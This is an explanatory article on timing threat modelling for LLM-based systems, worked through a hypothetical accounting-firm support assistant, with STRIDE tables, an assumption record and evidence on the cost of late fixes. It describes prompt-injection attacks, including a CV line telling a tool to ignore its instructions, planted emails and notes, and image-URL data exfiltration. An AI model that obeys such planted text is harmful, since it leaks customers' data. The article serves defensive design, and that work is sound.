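# When to threat-model an AI system: at design review, and before it gains tools, autonomy or more customers

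## What threat modelling is and why its timing has to be chosen

Threat modelling is a structured way of asking what could go wrong with a system, mainly through attack or misuse, and deciding what to do about it. Microsoft engineers developed much of the method for ordinary software from about 1999 onwards. Teams now apply it to systems built around large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. Standards bodies and legislators define it differently. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by fifteen practitioners and researchers, defines it as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about security and privacy. The representation is usually a drawing.

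Threat modelling produces a threat model, which is a written account of what a system protects, who might attack or misuse it and how, and what the team does about each threat. In the outline that Tufts University teaches, a threat model also lists the assumptions behind it so that someone can check them later. Teams need to choose when to threat-model because those assumptions can stop being true, which can make an unchanged threat model wrong six months after it was written.

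### Four questions

Most current practice is based on four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends their exact wording, and some of his reasons are relevant to when to ask them.

To answer "What are we working on?", the team needs a shared picture of the system, which can be a whiteboard sketch. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. Parts still under construction have what he calls "change energy", and the team can make security fixes there as part of work it was going to do anyway.

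"What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people without a security vocabulary can answer it. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can make a threat harder to carry out, remove the feature that creates it, pass the responsibility to someone else, or accept the threat. One of Shostack's examples is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents nobody looks at again, where the sensible answer is to stop collecting them.

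The last question, "Did we do a good job?", started as a mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram and filed the bugs. It grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Tufts material adds a comparison between the diagram and what the team built. Nobody can make that comparison at the design stage, so a threat model from that stage always leaves the question partly unanswered.

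### A support assistant and its diagram

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software plans an assistant, built on a language model, to draft answers to customers' support questions. An employee reads each draft, corrects it and sends it from an ordinary mail program.

To write a draft, the assistant reads three sources that outsiders can write to: customers' emails, the files attached to them, and the firm's public help forum. It also reads four private data stores: account records, invoices and payments, staff notes on past cases, and the internal support handbook. The model runs in the firm's own cloud account, and the draft appears on the staff member's screen as plain text. The assistant has no outbound channel (a way for data to leave the system). It cannot send email, call an outside service or load a web page.

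An asset is anything of value that the system has to protect, such as the invoices. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds assets that teams tend to neglect, including users' trust in the answers and the integrity of the instructions the model receives. An attacker is anyone who tries to take or damage an asset. Here that might be a stranger with an email address, a customer curious about a competitor's payments, or an employee. Microsoft also wants teams to model accidents, such as a hurried staff member who mistakes a wrong draft for expert judgement.

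The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, build it from four kinds of element:

- processes, which are running programs;
- data stores, such as files and databases;
- data flows, which are data in motion;
- interactors, the people and outside systems at the edges.

They also add the trust boundary, a dotted line marking where data or requests pass between parties that trust each other to different degrees. A first drawing shows the assistant as one process with two interactors (outsiders and support staff), four stores and nine flows: three from the outside sources, four from the stores, the staff member's request, and the draft that comes back. The most important trust boundary separates the outsiders from everything else.

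The number of boundaries to draw is a matter of judgement, and Hernan and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) draws eight for a healthcare assistant, with separate zones for the model, the software that orchestrates it and the logs, and treats flows inside any one zone as secure. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on flows inside a boundary but would not ignore them, because situations change and the boundary may turn out to be in the wrong place.

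### STRIDE

Once the diagram is done, the team has to find threats. Shostack reported while at Microsoft that brainstorming worked a lot better once people had some structure. The most common structure is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which breaks one security property. The AI examples below come from *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026).

| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example in an AI system |
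|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and logs the private code that users paste in |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An attacker plants triggers in training data so that the model later misclassifies certain inputs |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | Non-repudiation | Someone switches off the model's logs, and no one can trace a harmful answer to its cause |
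| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | Inputs designed to use as much computing power as possible slow the service down |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | A crafted prompt gets a model to produce content that its safety training should block |

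Some of these examples don't apply well to the accounting firm. It has not trained a model on its customers' records, so nobody can reconstruct them from the model. Its assistant would leak data by putting one customer's invoice into a draft meant for another. The last row also stretches the term "elevation of privilege", since forbidden text gives an attacker no new access. In the older sense, elevation of privilege begins when a stranger's email makes the assistant use rights that belong to the staff. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry too much about which label a threat deserves, and that applies here too.

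The method goes element by element. Processes can suffer all six kinds of threat, stores and flows can suffer tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and interactors (outside parties) can suffer spoofing and repudiation. For the assistant that makes 49 questions: six for the process, twelve for the stores, 27 for the flows and four for the interactors. The number grows quickly in a real system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small company's product that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports, which makes it fairly similar to the support assistant. It had ten processes, seven stores, 27 flows and two interactors, which makes 166 questions by the same rule.

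Even a full pass can miss the main threat. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods, all meant for AI systems, to the parts of that product that use a language model. They compared the results with a list of the ten leading risks for such applications from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The method built on STRIDE found data leaks and poisoned data but missed prompt injection, the first item on the list. The other two found it in all four processes under study. None of the three found a threat in the category "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model too much power to act. The study covered one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which items on the list. Still, a developer at the company called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that the developer had overlooked it too.

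In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) proposes keeping STRIDE for the whole system and adding a second list for the parts that contain a model. The list has eight prompts for discussion: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. The four questions stay the same. His colleague Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, argues that they work for any kind of system, but concedes that the boundaries are fuzzier in one built on a language model. Their firm sells training in the method, so neither is a neutral judge, and Dandy's concession is more useful than her general claim.

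### What a language model changes

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. If a program passes a customer's name to a database through a properly built query, the database treats it as a name, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives the firm's instructions, the staff member's request, the customer's email and the invoice as a single stream of text, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it.

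Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in content the model reads to change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the tool may do so. Security people call this indirect injection because the attacker never has access to the tool. In direct injection, he types the text into the chat himself. The text need not look like a command. Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a fond story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue.

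That variety defeats filters that look for known phrases. David C argues that the usual defence against this family of attacks, a strict separation between instructions and data, can't be applied inside a model, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Shostack calls it "currently unsolvable". Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that took in customer emails, using 50 hostile prompts run three times each. When they stripped markup from the emails and marked them as outside content, the share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%, which is still high for a system that reads invoices. The test used one small model in a sandbox and didn't show how well an attacker would do after studying the defence and rewriting the prompts.

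The prompt therefore has no equivalent of the diagram's dotted line around the outsiders. A stranger's email enters the same stream as the payment records, and nothing reliably marks it as less trustworthy.

The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence. Microsoft warns against using a low probability to discount a severe harm, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a service with global reach. Even a support desk that drafts 2,000 answers a day, with one bad leak in every 10,000 drafts, has a bad leak about every five days.

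Tools are functions outside the model that it can call, such as sending an email or querying a database. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, that without tools or lasting memory many failures end at the generated text, unless a person or another component acts on it. If the support assistant drafts a reply containing another customer's bank details, for example, the data leaks only if an employee sends it. Once the model can call tools, an injected instruction can lead straight to an action. David C measures the possible damage by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

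*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, treats the model as an asset to protect, a control that the design relies on, and a threat actor, all at once. A team that writes "the model will refuse" beside a threat is relying on the model as a control, even though strangers supply part of its instructions. Limits on what the surrounding system allows protect more reliably, but product teams tend to relax them as the system proves useful.

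### Early, late and in between

At the design stage the team can change anything by redrawing a diagram, but it also knows the least about the system. Hernan and colleagues show this with an example system that collects sales files for analysis. Their diagram appears to put the collecting program and its database on one machine, but they point out that the modeller may have assumed this wrongly, or that the question may still be undecided. If the two are on separate machines, the data passing between them needs much the same attention as data arriving over the internet. The accounting firm, similarly, cannot yet know how often staff will send drafts without reading them. Microsoft says threat modelling works only on the system as it actually operates, "not the simplified version of design docs", and nobody can fully meet that standard before the system exists.

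Waiting for the facts also has drawbacks. Shostack compares late changes to moving poured concrete, and in software, changing a file format or log message forces changes in the programs that depend on it. Apart from any money that early work saves, he reports that finding problems late leaves a team with fewer choices and starts arguments about priorities.

One compromise is to threat-model all the time, and some practitioners come close to advising this. Izar Tarandach, one of the Manifesto's contributors, tells teams to "threat model every story", a story being a small unit of planned work. The Manifesto recommends "early and frequent analysis". Neither recommendation helps a team decide which of this month's forty edits deserves two hours of several people's time. The developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues already wanted templates and links to their ticketing system before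 they would adopt any method.

Hernan and colleagues write that threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems, because joining them breaks assumptions that each part relied on. Their example is someone connecting a program to the internet when it was never meant for that. The same thing happens when a team gives an existing AI system a new power. The old diagram may still show every part correctly, even though the conclusion the team drew from it is now false.

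The accounting firm's assistant will go through this three times. In its first threat model, outsiders can plant instructions and the assistant can reach private data, but nothing leaves unless a member of staff sends it. The firm first adds an email tool, which gives the assistant an outbound channel, though a person must approve each message before it goes. Some months later the firm removes this approval step for routine replies, so no one reads those before the customer does. Then it sells the assistant to 40 other firms and serves them all from one build, meaning a single version of the software, prompts, model and settings. One process can now read records belonging to companies that have no reason to trust each other, some of which compete.

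## Threat modelling at design review, before anything is built

Design review is the meeting or document check at which an organisation approves a planned system before anyone builds it. At this stage the accounting firm has a four-page proposal, a sketch of the assistant and a product manager who wants it running by spring. The threat-modelling session should happen in the week before the review, or during the review if the system is small, so that the approvers can still change the proposal.

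Guides differ on how early to start. *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017), from the industry non-profit SAFECode, advises teams to begin once they know the system's main components and what each does. A team that starts earlier may waste time redoing the work as the structure changes. A team that starts much later may find that security needs a structural change after the project has spent its time and money. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* recommends starting in the concept or planning phase, and GitLab's staff guide, *Threat Modeling HowTo*, says it is never too early. The difference is small in practice, because OWASP's early version is a rough model that the team refines as details arrive.

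GitLab compares two drawings of a program that runs in a customer's own server cluster and reports back to GitLab. The first joins two boxes with an arrow labelled "talks to", which GitLab considers correct but too simple to yield many detailed threats. The second shows a proxy, the server component behind it, the main application, the service that stores code, and the protocols between them. From the second drawing, a team can ask whether the connection uses encryption and whether one customer's program could impersonate another's.

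An AI team has enough detail to threat-model a design when it can draw where the text comes from, which stores the model reads and where its output goes. Less detail is a poor basis because threats depend on assumptions, such as whether a public network connects two parts, and a team understands those assumptions precisely only when the breakdown into parts becomes concrete (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*). The team doesn't need any code to do this. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, is for people who are still writing a specification.

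The latest sensible moment is just before the firm acts on a choice that it can't cheaply undo.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

A choice becomes hard to reverse when people, stored data or other software come to depend on it. Six such choices come up in most AI systems that handle private information.

The data the model reads affects all the others. For each source, the team asks who can write to it and whose information it holds. Customers' emails, attachments and forum posts are untrusted content, meaning text or files that an outsider can write and the model will read. The staff notes also contain outsiders' text, even though they sit in a private store, because support staff paste parts of customers' emails into them. The proposal also has the assistant search every customer's notes for similar past problems, which would put other customers' information into the prompt. Dehghantanha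 and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, warn that a search without access checks can bring up documents the user has no right to see. Staff would resist losing that search after a year of using it to write better drafts.

The team also has to decide whose permissions the assistant acts under. It could have its own account that opens all four stores, use the login of the employee who asked, or receive a narrow right for each case. One broad account is the easiest to build, but a planted instruction could then reach everything in the stores. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's guide, argues for limiting rights by task as well as by tool. Narrowing a broad account later is slow, because features will have come to rely on rights nobody listed, and engineers find out which ones when something breaks. At the accounting firm, the lookup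 software could take the customer number only from the case system. An email asking for "the invoices of customer 4417 as well" would then not change which records the assistant gets.

The first version of the assistant has no tools, since ordinary software fetches the records and adds them to the prompt. The reviewers should still decide which tools it may ever have. The product manager expects it to send email one day, so the team can leave room for software outside the model that checks each recipient. Nobody wants the assistant to change bank details or issue refunds, so the firm can rule those out now, before someone builds a convenient connection to the payment system and other staff start to use it.

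An approval step requires a person to agree before an action goes ahead. The design already has a strong one, almost by accident, because only an employee can send a draft. Microsoft wants teams to establish where the system needs human approval and how it enforces that. Here, the system has no connection to the mail server, which is a more reliable safeguard than expecting staff to check the drafts, because tired staff may skip the check. Removing an approval step can take an afternoon, but restoring it means slower replies or more staff, because the firm will have planned its staffing without it.

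Memory is anything the system keeps from one session and uses in another. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification, an attack through the prompt usually lasts one session, while an attack through writable memory persists and can act as a backdoor. Deleting a memory later also deletes whatever users found helpful in it, and the planted parts are hard to tell from the rest. The firm decides to give the assistant no memory, but the staff notes act as memory anyway, because an employee may save a draft there and the assistant may read it a month later.

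The proposal doesn't mention other companies, so reviewers could easily forget to ask about shared components. When one running system serves several customer organisations, called tenants, the components they share can leak data between them. If the sales team already hopes to sell to other companies, the engineers should hear about it at design review. They could then label each record with the organisation that owns it, which takes little work while there is only one organisation. Adding the label later means going through every store, log and temporary copy.

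### Inputs and people

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends setting aside at least two hours. The team usually spends the first hour agreeing how the system works and the second on threats and responses. The organiser prepares a list of uses and, if possible, a draft diagram beforehand, and appoints someone to take notes. If two hours are not enough, the team splits the system and reviews the parts separately. Covering all 49 STRIDE questions for the assistant in the second hour would leave about 73 seconds for each, so the team has to choose which ones to spend longer on.

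The accounting firm's organiser brings:

- the proposal and a draft data-flow diagram;
- a list of the data sources, with who can write to each and who may read it;
- the product manager's wishes for the next year, including the unlikely ones;
- a handful of real support emails, with at least one that is long, angry and full of attachments.

SAFECode considers the product owner and the technical experts essential, and sees value in including testers and sometimes documentation writers. It warns that threat models tend to get worse as the group shrinks, because fewer people bring what they know about the system. At the accounting firm, the support team lead matters as much as the engineers, since she is the one who knows that staff paste emails into their notes. Someone should also understand prompt injection. A firm without a security specialist can still hold the session, and SAFECode lists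 the belief that it can't as a myth.

SAFECode also describes "Eureka moments", in which a designer explains how a part works and an implementer interrupts to say that it doesn't work like that. At design review nobody has built the part yet, so there may be no implementer to interrupt. The best substitutes are the people who do the job by hand today.

Some firms now have AI write the first draft of a threat model. GitLab has made an AI agent the main way for its staff to create one. The agent asks about the feature, draws a diagram and proposes threats, and an employee confirms each threat. The feature team then checks the result against how the feature really works, and the security team reviews it. GitLab reports noticeably weaker coverage from smaller models, though its guide has no figures. Before a system is built, the feature team can check the draft only against the proposal and its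 own knowledge, so it could easily miss a wrong guess about the design if the draft is fluent.

### Drawing a system that does not exist

The diagram uses the same symbols as for a finished system, but the team should mark which parts it has decided on, which it has only proposed and which it doesn't know. Solid and dashed lines are enough for this. Microsoft's design-review guide recommends labelling each arrow with its data type and protocol. A blank label shows the team what it hasn't decided.

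When a design detail is undecided, it's safer to draw the less secure version. Hernan and colleagues' example left open whether a program and its database shared a machine. A cautious team would have drawn two machines and noted that this was a guess.

Drawing the system can also reveal parts that nobody had proposed. Microsoft wants AI systems to log prompts and context so that investigators can trace a bad output to its cause. At the accounting firm, a full log of prompts would contain copies of customers' invoices and emails, which makes it a fifth private store. The log and the flow that fills it add six questions to the 49. The team has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it, which is easier before it holds any data.

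### Listing threats

Going through the diagram element by element ensures the team looks at everything, but it can miss attacks that pass through several elements. Schneider describes an assistant whose email intake, document search, model and tool connections each pass a STRIDE check. An attacker can still send an email that changes what the assistant searches for, then what it plans, then which tool it calls, and every step uses the system as designed. He cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything, as an example. He recommends choosing an entry point and following the attacker's text through the system, asking at each step what could go wrong and what happens if the control there fails.

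He also has teams write the attacker's goal in the form that product teams use for features. For the accounting firm, a team might write, "As a customer, I want my email to make the assistant quote a competitor's invoices, so that I learn what they pay." The team then has an attacker to imagine, a place to start on the diagram and a consequence to rank. If nobody can think of a person who would want the outcome, Schneider regards it as a worry and usually not a threat. That rule suits deliberate attacks, but nobody intends an accident, so the team needs to list accidents separately, beginning with a hurried employee sending a wrong draft.

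The team can't yet test how the model responds to hostile text, and may not have chosen a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun get around this by assuming that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, whatever protections its maker built in. The team can then ask what would happen if the model followed one, instead of arguing about whether it would. The assumption is pessimistic, since a good model will resist many of the attacks on the list, but the team doesn't have to revise it when the firm changes models.

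According to Microsoft's design-review guide, a well-written threat includes who acts, what must already be true, what they do and how it affects assets and users. For AI systems, Microsoft ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to decide how to respond. For example, a person may handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Ranking by impact suits a design review, where any estimate of likelihood would be a guess.

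### "Never do" limits and mitigations

Microsoft recommends setting clear "never do" boundaries for actions the system must not take whatever the benefit. The accounting firm sets three for its assistant, which must never retrieve records of a customer other than the one on the open case, send anything itself, or change a record.

Each of these limits needs a mechanism outside the model to enforce it, because a limit written only into the prompt depends on the model to follow it. Here the lookup software enforces the limit on records, the lack of any mail permission or network route prevents sending, and an account with read-only rights prevents changes. If the team can't find such a mechanism for a limit, it should record that limit as unenforced.

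The same goes for mitigations in general. Microsoft's list for AI systems includes minimal access to tools, lists of permitted sources and outside services, and checks on output before data leaves, all of which limit the damage when the model misinterprets its input. Schneider wants at least two independent controls for every high-priority step in an attack, so that one failure doesn't open the whole path. When no reasonable control exists, Microsoft advises teams to rethink the feature rather than accept the risk by default.

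Writing a mitigation in the meeting notes doesn't protect anyone unless it is also carried out. GitLab asks for a separate work item for each threat, with a named person and a due date. The item first goes to the project manager, who reassigns it. Under Microsoft's design-review guide, the work isn't finished until the team has also created items for testing the mitigations.

The session at the accounting firm produces this table:

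| Who does what | What must be true first | Consequence | Decision and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hides instructions in an email so that the draft quotes a competitor's invoices | The assistant can read other customers' records while drafting | A hurried employee sends the draft and a competitor's finances leak | Look up only the customer on the open case, using the number in the case system (lead engineer) |
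| A stranger posts a false fix on the help forum, with a link to a fake login page | The assistant reads posts by anyone | Staff pass the link on with the firm's authority | Use only forum answers that staff have marked as correct (support lead) |
| A customer plants instructions in an email that an employee pastes into the notes | The assistant reads the notes | Drafts on that customer's later cases go wrong and nobody knows why | Treat the notes as untrusted content, and drop the search across all customers' notes (lead engineer) |
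| An employee from another department reads the prompt log | The log keeps full prompts | Customers' invoices reach people with no reason to see them | Limit access to two people and delete entries after 30 days (operations) |
| A hurried employee sends a wrong draft about a tax deadline | The draft looks as confident as a correct one | A customer pays a penalty | Accept for the trial, and count how often staff correct such drafts (product manager) |

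The first three decisions change what the firm will build. The second also means the support lead will have to find someone to go through the many useful forum answers that have no staff mark.

### The assumption record

The table is only as good as the facts the threat model relies on. The assumption record lists these facts, each with the change that would make it false. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) defines assumptions as statements, true or not, about a system's domain, functions and security. Assumptions come up both while a team draws the diagram and while it analyses the threats, so the notetaker has to listen for them from the start. Phrases such as "that's only internal" are a good sign that someone has made one.

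*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of a real online service that generates and delivers invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and security experts wrote five. The students used 58% of their assumptions to rule out a threat, and the experts used 74% of theirs. But 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' came with no explanation of their role in the analysis. One read simply "passwords are encrypted". About a third of all the assumptions contained no security terms, so an engineer who later changed something they described might not realise that a security decision depended on it.

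The study covers one system, and the experts' share rests on only 38 assumptions, so the exact percentages matter little. The more important finding is that assumptions often rule threats out. If one of these assumptions later becomes false, the threat returns, but the team has already crossed it off its list. Some assumptions are false from the start. The researchers judged that 23 of the 91 students had made at least one implausible assumption, such as that a payslip or invoice holds nothing very sensitive.

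Van Landuyt and Joosen also describe a template of Shostack's that records the impact if an assumption is wrong, whom to ask and who is following up. For a system that will keep changing, two more entries help: the change that would make the assumption false, and the place where that change would show. These entries force the team to write something checkable. A first attempt at the accounting firm might be "the assistant is an internal tool". Staff would probably go on saying that after the assistant had started emailing customers, so no change would ever seem to contradict it. The five the firm ends up with are narrower:

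| Assumption | What relies on it | Change that makes it false | Where the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's account can only read, and its server has no route to the internet | Planted instructions cannot send data out or alter records | Someone adds a write permission, a mail connection or an outside address | The permissions file, where an automatic test fails if anyone edits it |
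| An employee reads every draft before a customer does | A person can stop a wrong or manipulated draft | The firm lets some replies go out unread, or staff stop reading | The release checklist, and a monthly comparison of sent emails with drafts |
| The draft screen shows plain text and loads nothing from the web | A draft cannot leak data by itself | Someone turns on images, formatting or link previews | The screen's settings file |
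| Nothing carries over from one case to the next except through the staff notes | Planted text stops with the case unless it reaches the notes | Someone adds memory or saved conversations | A new store on the diagram |
| Only the firm's own support staff use the assistant, and each may see every record it can read | Showing a draft to the wrong employee leaks nothing | Another company's staff receive logins | The list of organisations in the login system |

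The assumption about plain text matters because, if the screen loaded images, an injected instruction could make the draft include an image whose web address contains the customer's bank details. The employee's browser would send that address to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. The screen would then be an outbound channel, even though people wouldn't normally call it a tool.

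Each of these changes is a trigger, meaning the team must revisit the threat model before the change goes live. To add the email tool, an engineer will have to edit the permissions file, and the test will then fail. The plan to send routine replies without anyone reading them first directly contradicts the record. When the firm sells the assistant to other firms, the last assumption becomes false as soon as one of their users logs in.

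Some changes won't show up in the record this way. Staff may gradually stop reading drafts without anyone editing a file, so beside the assumption that they read them, the record also includes a monthly comparison of drafts and sent emails. If most emails match their drafts exactly, either the drafts are very good or nobody is reading them, and the support lead should find out which.

### What the design cannot settle

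However well the session goes, the team will still lack three pieces of information. It won't know how the chosen model will behave with the firm's prompts, customers' odd phrasing and deliberately hostile text. It also won't have the exact definitions of future tools, which include each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description that the model reads. Schneider points out that such a description can hide instructions, so a team can't fully assess a tool until it sees the final wording. Finally, the team can only guess at users' habits. The support lead can say what her staff do today, but they have never had a machine that writes their answers.

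The session can partly make up for this missing information. Reviewers don't yet know how the model will behave, so they can assume it may follow any instruction. A list of tools the assistant may never have partly makes up for the missing tool definitions. There is no good substitute for data on people's habits, so reviewers can only plan to measure them once people use the system.

In a 2026 post on AI risk, Microsoft tells teams to model the system as it actually operates, which is hard to do at design review. Teams would need to know how users interact with the system, how the software assembles prompts and memory, and which outside data comes in and how far it is trusted. They would also need to know which tools the system can invoke, whether it acts by itself, and where people must approve its actions. Microsoft finds that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, where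 everyone assumes another part enforces the rule. Design documents rarely describe these gaps.

A team that threat-models only its proposal has analysed a system that may never exist. For example, during the build an engineer might have the software save finished drafts overnight so that similar questions load faster. The drafts would then carry over between cases, and this change would appear in neither the proposal nor the diagram.

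But this is a reason to add a second pass once a working version exists, not to delay the first. Most of what Microsoft wants teams to understand, including the data sources, tools, degree of independence and approval steps, is chosen before the system is built. Teams that wait until it operates examine those choices after other things depend on them. Only users' behaviour has to wait entirely. Teams can examine the assembly of prompts in part at design review, because they plan it and then build something slightly different. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* has teams document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions in the design phase and also map the real system, and the 2026 post ends by recommending that they start early and return often. The Threat Modeling Manifesto also values continuous refinement over a single delivery.

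The accounting firm does the second pass during the trial, before the whole support desk gets the assistant. The same people follow one real case from email to reply, correct the old diagram wherever it differs, and check the five assumptions. The firm may never do this pass, because it already has a document called a threat model and the release date is near. If the firm puts the pass on the release checklist at design review, with a name beside it, skipping it is at least a visible decision.

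### Signs of a session held too early or too late

A threat-modelling session held too early produces threats that would fit almost any product, such as "an attacker compromises the assistant" or "customer data leaks". Schneider notes that a goal this vague stays vague however far the team breaks it down, and that the meeting drifts into listing every control anyone has heard of. The team can check for this by replacing the assistant's name in the list of threats with that of the firm's payroll software. If the threats still make sense, the team hasn't yet analysed the assistant.

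Another sign is an unchanged design. In a useful session, somebody usually crosses out an arrow or narrows a permission, as the accounting firm did with the search across notes. An unchanged design can also mean the proposal was good or the right people weren't in the room, so this sign is stronger when the threats are generic too. The team should then write down which facts it lacked and meet again when it has them. It shouldn't file the result as the threat model, because people will later mistake it for one.

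When a threat-modelling session is held too late, every finding ends up as an accepted risk. Suppose the accounting firm had met after two months of building, when the search across all customers' notes was finished and had been shown to the directors. The support lead would have pointed out that the notes contain text written by outsiders. Everyone would have agreed this was a problem, someone would have suggested a line in the prompt telling the model to be careful, and the risk would have gone into the register as accepted. GitLab warns its staff that fixing insecure design decisions can be complex and disruptive, and people who face that kind of work two weeks before launch find reasons to avoid it.

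Accepting a risk is still legitimate, and the firm accepted one at its own timely session. A session is timely if the team had a practical alternative to accepting the risk. One way to check is to write the easiest alternative beside each accepted risk. If nearly all of them involve rebuilding part of the system, the session was late.

A late session is still worth holding. SAFECode points out that the next development cycle can reduce a system's existing risks, and that managers may want to know about them even if nobody plans any changes. OWASP advises against modelling a whole existing system at once, because the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. It recommends focusing on new features, assuming that attackers have already found the weaknesses in the old parts and the owners have fixed them. An AI assistant in its first months has no such history. In a late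 session on one, the team should begin with the choices that are hard to reverse and work out which of them the firm can still reasonably undo.

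## What is known about the savings from modelling early

People usually justify a threat-modelling session at design review by saying that the average flaw costs many times more to fix later. OWASP tells teams that they gain more by modelling threats earlier, though it also says the benefit is usually difficult to quantify. Supporters of early sessions also argue that some choices, such as whose permissions the assistant acts under, are open only until other things depend on them. This second argument concerns a handful of decisions, so it can hold even if the average flaw costs no more to fix later.

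### Where the "100 times" figure comes from

The American software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that fixes grow more expensive as a project goes on, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the cost curve famous. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect to that book or to Boehm's related work. The curve combines figures from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. It shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, while Boehm's figures for small projects give a flatter curve. Nobody can recheck the calculation, because the original researchers didn't publish their data points. For two of the four companies it isn't clear whether "cost" means hours or money.

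The figure that people attribute to IBM has a separate history. A textbook by Roger Pressman states that an error costing 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In an online note titled *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, who researches the evidence behind common claims in software engineering, reports that the institute was an internal training programme for IBM's employees and did no research that he could trace. If the ratios are based on any project data, those data date from 1981 or earlier.

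Later writers nevertheless cited the notes as an IBM study, and a 2007 book on security metrics called them a "monograph". Bossavit's *Rubric* also quotes a 2006 article that attributes a release-to-design ratio of four or five to the same institute, whereas Pressman gives 60 to 100. Hillel Wayne concludes in the newsletter Computer Things that the IBM study doesn't exist. The course notes may well have existed, but nobody has produced a study.

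Old working methods may explain some of the steepness in the figures that do rest on data. *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, on sicpers.info, re-examines the book's sources for the claim. One was a study of a process in which programmers wrote all the code before first compiling it, so even a missing punctuation mark counted as a defect to find and rework. A modern editor flags that mistake as the programmer types.

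Evidence from real projects since then is mixed. Menzies and colleagues report that engineers from IBM and Toshiba told a series of workshops that fixes after delivery cost 117 and 137 times as much as early ones on large projects. The engineers gave no raw data. NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

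### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The median team had six people and the median project lasted about two months. All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their own work and log the phases where they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it caught. The resulting time per defect covers finding the defect, fixing it and checking the fix.

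If delay made fixes much harder, defects from an early phase should take far longer to deal with in late testing. Mostly they didn't:

| Where the defect came in | Median minutes at the first check | Median minutes in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 13 |

Only one rise was statistically significant. Defects from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing, which is three times as long, far short of 100 times. Even the slowest tenth of fixes showed no large jump. The researchers conclude that the effect can't be assumed on every project, but they don't claim it never occurs.

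The test could have missed a moderate rise. The median fix time for requirements defects nearly doubled by system testing, but the middle half of those fix times spanned 108 minutes, and with that much variation a real doubling can look like chance. A doubling in the time spent on late fixes would matter to a team, even though it is far smaller than the increase in Boehm's curve.

The choice of projects also matters. The Team Software Process has developers review their own work and then each other's at every phase, and these teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Menzies and colleagues argue in one place that the method mainly records what a project does, and in another that its primary purpose is to reduce risk. If the second description is right, the flat figures may partly result from this early checking, and they would be weak evidence about teams that skip it. Two of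 the four researchers also worked for the institute that developed the method.

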